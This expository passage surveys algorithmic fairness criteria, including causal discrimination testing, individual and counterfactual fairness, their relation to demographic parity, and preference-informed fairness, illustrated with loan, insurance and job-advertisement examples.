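### Changing only the protected attribute

In *Fairness Testing*, Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) call software free of causal discrimination if it gives the same output for any two people who differ only in a protected attribute. They measure causal discrimination as the share of possible inputs for which changing the attribute changes the output.

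"Fairness Testing: Testing Software for Discrimination" gives the example of a loan program that lends to a random 30% of purple applicants and to the 30% of green applicants with the most savings. The approval rates match, but many applicants would get a different decision if only their colour changed. The paper's tool, Themis, automatically generates pairs of inputs that differ only in a characteristic such as colour, and it can test a program without being given the correct decisions. The paper tests 20 programs, 12 of them from earlier work on avoiding discrimination. Methods for removing discrimination often failed, and at times the programs discriminated on as much as 98% of some range of inputs.

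Individual fairness rules out causal discrimination if the metric assigns distance 0 between each applicant and a copy that differs only in the protected attribute. The condition must then cover all possible applicants, since the copy usually isn't a real person. Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe this kind of invariance as a special case of the Lipschitz condition. Invariance alone doesn't guarantee individual fairness. For example, a bank that approves only applicants with surnames from A to M ignores race, but it treats nearly identical borrowers in opposite ways.

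A rule that doesn't use race as an input passes the test automatically, even if it uses a postal code that strongly indicates race. Any rule that passes also makes the same decisions as a rule without race as an input, so the test amounts to a check for fairness through blindness. Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge that a program using only income and savings can still favour older people, who tend to have more of both.

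The metric this requires also conflicts with awareness. Dwork and colleagues wanted the minority engineer and the majority financier to be close together, for example at distance 0. Changing only the engineer's group gives a majority engineer, and changing only the financier's group gives a minority financier. If neither change adds any distance, the triangle inequality puts all four people at distance 0 from one another, and the bank can no longer reward talent.

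Fleisher similarly objects that training a model to be insensitive to protected attributes rules out corrective measures. A college that treats a Black applicant with an SAT score of 1250 like a white applicant with 1400 will normally treat a Black and a white applicant who both scored 1250 differently. Under the insensitivity criterion, this difference in treatment is discrimination, whatever the reason for it.

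### Changing what the attribute influences

If someone had been born a different race or gender, much else in their file might be different too. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, therefore use a causal model, a set of equations for how each feature depends on other features and on unobserved background factors. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, give a small example, with gender equal to 1 for men and 0 for women:

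education = gender + academic talent

income = gender + 2 × education + earning talent

Take a man whose education and income are both 1 on these scales. Finding his counterfactual twin takes three steps:

1. Work out his background factors. His academic talent is 1 − 1 = 0, and his earning talent is 1 − 1 − 2 = −2.
2. Change gender to 0 and keep the talents.
3. Recalculate the rest. The twin has an education of 0 and an income of −2.

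Counterfactual fairness requires the same chances for the man and his twin. In general,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every outcome y and every possible value a′. Here A is the protected attribute, X the other features and U the background factors, while Ŷ_{A←a′} is the decision after setting the attribute to a′. If the data don't determine U, the formula averages over its possible values. A rule always satisfies the requirement if it uses only things that the attribute doesn't influence, such as the two talents.

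Counterfactual fairness can require treating two people differently when their records differ only in race, which the test for causal discrimination forbids. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. Suppose a driver's liking for red equals their aggression, plus 1 for members of that race. An insurer that ignores race and sets prices by liking for red overcharges members of that race. An insurer that subtracts the 1 sets prices by aggression alone and is counterfactually fair, but it charges a member of that race less than another driver who likes red equally.

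*A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) observes that the two criteria coincide if the attribute influences none of the other features that the rule uses, and adds that counterfactual and individual fairness would then be indistinguishable. The second claim holds only if individual fairness is limited to pairs of people who differ only in the attribute, because the Lipschitz condition also restricts how a rule treats people who differ in other ways.

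Whether individual fairness implies counterfactual fairness depends on the metric. If the metric adds up the differences in education and income, the man and his twin are at distance 1 + 3 = 4, so individual fairness allows a bank to approve one and refuse the other. Ehyaei and colleagues instead require a distance of 0 between twins, and small distances for small changes in the other background factors. An earlier paper, *Causal Fair Metric* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2023), shows that such a metric compares people only by background factors other than the protected attribute.

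Under this metric, individual fairness implies counterfactual fairness, because twins must get identical treatment. The converse fails here too, since an insurer that uses a sharp cutoff in aggression can be counterfactually fair but not individually fair.

Under a metric based on job performance, individual fairness and counterfactual fairness do not imply each other. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) describe a company where being a woman raises performance by 1, while a biased executive adds 1 to every man's salary. If a woman were a man, she would perform 1 worse but receive the bonus of 1, so she would earn the same. The company is therefore counterfactually fair, yet it pays a man more than a woman who performs equally well. Paying strictly for performance would satisfy individual fairness under this metric but violate counterfactual fairness, because a woman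 would earn less if she were a man. Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that counterfactual fairness can hide discrimination when two effects cancel out.

### The cost of needing a causal model

Kusner and colleagues concede that specifying the equations is a strong assumption. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that even knowing which features influence which is generally not enough to calculate the effect on an individual from data, since nobody observes the same person as both a man and a woman. In *Causal Fair Metric*, Ehyaei and colleagues show that neither observations nor experiments guarantee that one can learn the metric without assumptions about the causal model. They use labels indicating which people are close, so the approach again needs something like human arbiters.

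It is also unclear what changing someone's race means. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) mentions that one way around this is to change only how a decision maker perceives race, for instance through the name on a job application. That experiment is feasible, but it leaves out race's earlier effects on schooling or income, which were the reason for using a causal model.

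Fleisher's objection about corrective measures is weaker against counterfactual fairness. Suppose unequal access to test preparation lowers Black applicants' SAT scores by 150 points. A Black applicant who scored 1250 would then have scored 1400 if white, and counterfactual fairness requires the same decision in both cases, which corrects for the gap. It still forbids any preference beyond the effects in the causal model, such as one meant to increase diversity. A variant called path-specific fairness lets the attribute influence decisions through some causal paths but not others. Nilforoshan and colleagues give the example of a committee that considers race directly for affirmative action but blocks its influence through a culturally biased test.

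Their own objection is a proof that the common causal criteria, including this variant, almost always lead a college to a policy that everyone who values both academic preparation and diversity would reject in favour of another. In their example, the college ends up with fewer graduates and a less diverse student body than it could have had. One prominent causal definition requires the college to admit every applicant with the same probability. This is a serious drawback, though someone who thinks a college owes each applicant a certain kind of treatment, whatever the total results, could accept it.

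### Whether counterfactual fairness is really parity

Recent papers disagree about whether counterfactual fairness adds anything to statistical parity, also called demographic parity. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) reports a 2023 finding by Rosenblatt and Witter that every counterfactually fair rule satisfies parity, and that every rule satisfying parity can be modified to become counterfactually fair. The paper concludes that the two criteria are equivalent.

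Counterfactual fairness isn't equivalent to demographic parity, because a rule that satisfies parity may still need modifying to be counterfactually fair. In the self-fulfilling prophecy, for example, the bank satisfies parity, but a strong minority applicant would have got a loan as a member of the majority. Silva (2024) rejects the equivalence in the title of *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. Counterfactual fairness doesn't always imply parity either. If the groups differ in background factors that the protected attribute didn't cause, a counterfactually fair rule can approve them at different rates. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) likewise notes that counterfactual fairness doesn't necessarily produce fairness between groups.

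*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) proves that, under its causal model, counterfactual fairness amounts to parity among people who share the same value of a variable V, the part of a person that stays fixed when the group changes. For example, if V is talent, equally talented people must have the same distribution of predictions in both groups. If talent is distributed equally across the groups, the groups also have the same distribution of predictions overall.

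*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* describes parity in terms of changes to the population instead of changes to a person. Parity holds exactly when changing each group's share of applicants leaves the overall approval rate the same. If a bank approves 80% of one group and 40% of the other, its overall rate falls from 80% to 40% as the second group grows from none of the applicants to all of them.

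Twins may also be treated unfairly even when they receive the same prediction. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) proposes individual effort parity, which requires that the smallest effort that would get a rejected applicant approved be the same for the applicant's twin. A bank would violate this criterion if it refused both a woman and her male twin but required her to save another $5,000 for approval and him only $1,000.

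### Differences that people prefer

None of the criteria so far depends on what people want. That matters little for loans, which nearly every applicant wants, but a lot for job advertisements. For example, a website might show each visitor one advertisement. Ana and Ben are equally qualified engineers, so the distance between them is 0. Ana would rather see a remote job and Ben an office job. Carla isn't an engineer and is at distance 1 from both, but like Ana, she prefers the remote job. All three prefer either job to an advertisement for shoes.

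A rule is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's chances to their own. Kim, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Informed Fairness*, find this too strict for the website and individual fairness too strict for the users. Their alternative, preference-informed fairness, requires that for every two people x and y there be some list of chances p such that

D(p, M(y)) ≤ d(x, y), and x likes M(x) at least as much as p.

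The website may depart from individual fairness if the person does at least as well as under some treatment the Lipschitz condition would have allowed. *On Fairness and Stability in Two-Sided Matchings* (2021) states that, at distance 0, two equally qualified doctors get the same chances or each prefers their own.

| Ana sees | Ben sees | Carla sees | Individually fair | Envy-free | Preference-informed |
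|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either job, 50% each | Either job, 50% each | Shoes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Remote job | Office job | Remote job | No | Yes | Yes |
| Remote job | Office job | Shoes | No | No | Yes |
| Office job | Remote job | Shoes | No | No | No |

The first two rows show that individual fairness and envy-freeness don't imply each other. Each implies preference-informed fairness under any metric, because p can be x's own chances if the rule is individually fair and y's chances if it is envy-free. The third row shows that neither converse holds. Kim and colleagues also prove that building preferences into the metric can't solve the problem in general, since for some preferences no metric permits exactly the envy-free rules.

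If everybody wants a loan, envy-freeness requires the same chance for all, so it implies individual fairness under every metric. Preference-informed fairness is then the same as individual fairness with total variation, because Ana's chance may be at most d below Ben's and Ben's at most d below Ana's, where d is the distance between them. This is the Lipschitz condition. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023) uses another kind of envy-freeness, under which nobody would want to change their group. For a loan that everyone wants, this amounts to ruling out causal discrimination if the bank's other data about a person don't depend on the group.

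The gain from preference-informed fairness can be large when tastes differ. If equally qualified users each care about only one of ten advertisements, and each advertisement appeals to a tenth of them, an individually fair website can show users the one they want only a tenth of the time on average. Preference-informed fairness lets it do so every time. For common kinds of preferences, the new requirements are also linear inequalities, so the website can still find its best rule efficiently.

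But preference-informed fairness permits this gain without requiring it. In a construction by Kim and colleagues, everyone wants to see the same job advertisement, but the website earns more by showing shoes to half the users and watches to the other half. Individual fairness requires the website to treat all users alike, and its most profitable choice is then to show everyone the job advertisement. Preference-informed fairness allows the website to show shoes and watches because no user envies another, so no one sees the job advertisement. Kim and colleagues suggest also requiring that each user do at least as well as under a chosen individually fair rule.

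The website also has to know what people want. Kim and colleagues point out that when a job advertisement competes with one for toys, individual fairness requires the website to show the job to a qualified parent as often as to an equally qualified person without children, even if the parent would rather see toys. Preference-informed fairness drops this requirement, which makes sense if the parent does prefer toys. But if the website only guesses that mothers prefer toys, it can hide jobs from them and call the result fair. Kim and colleagues warn that estimates of preferences may be less accurate for minorities. They also accept that society may sometimes want equal treatment even when it goes against people's preferences. That seems right for jobs, because people may lack interest in a job after being discouraged in the past.
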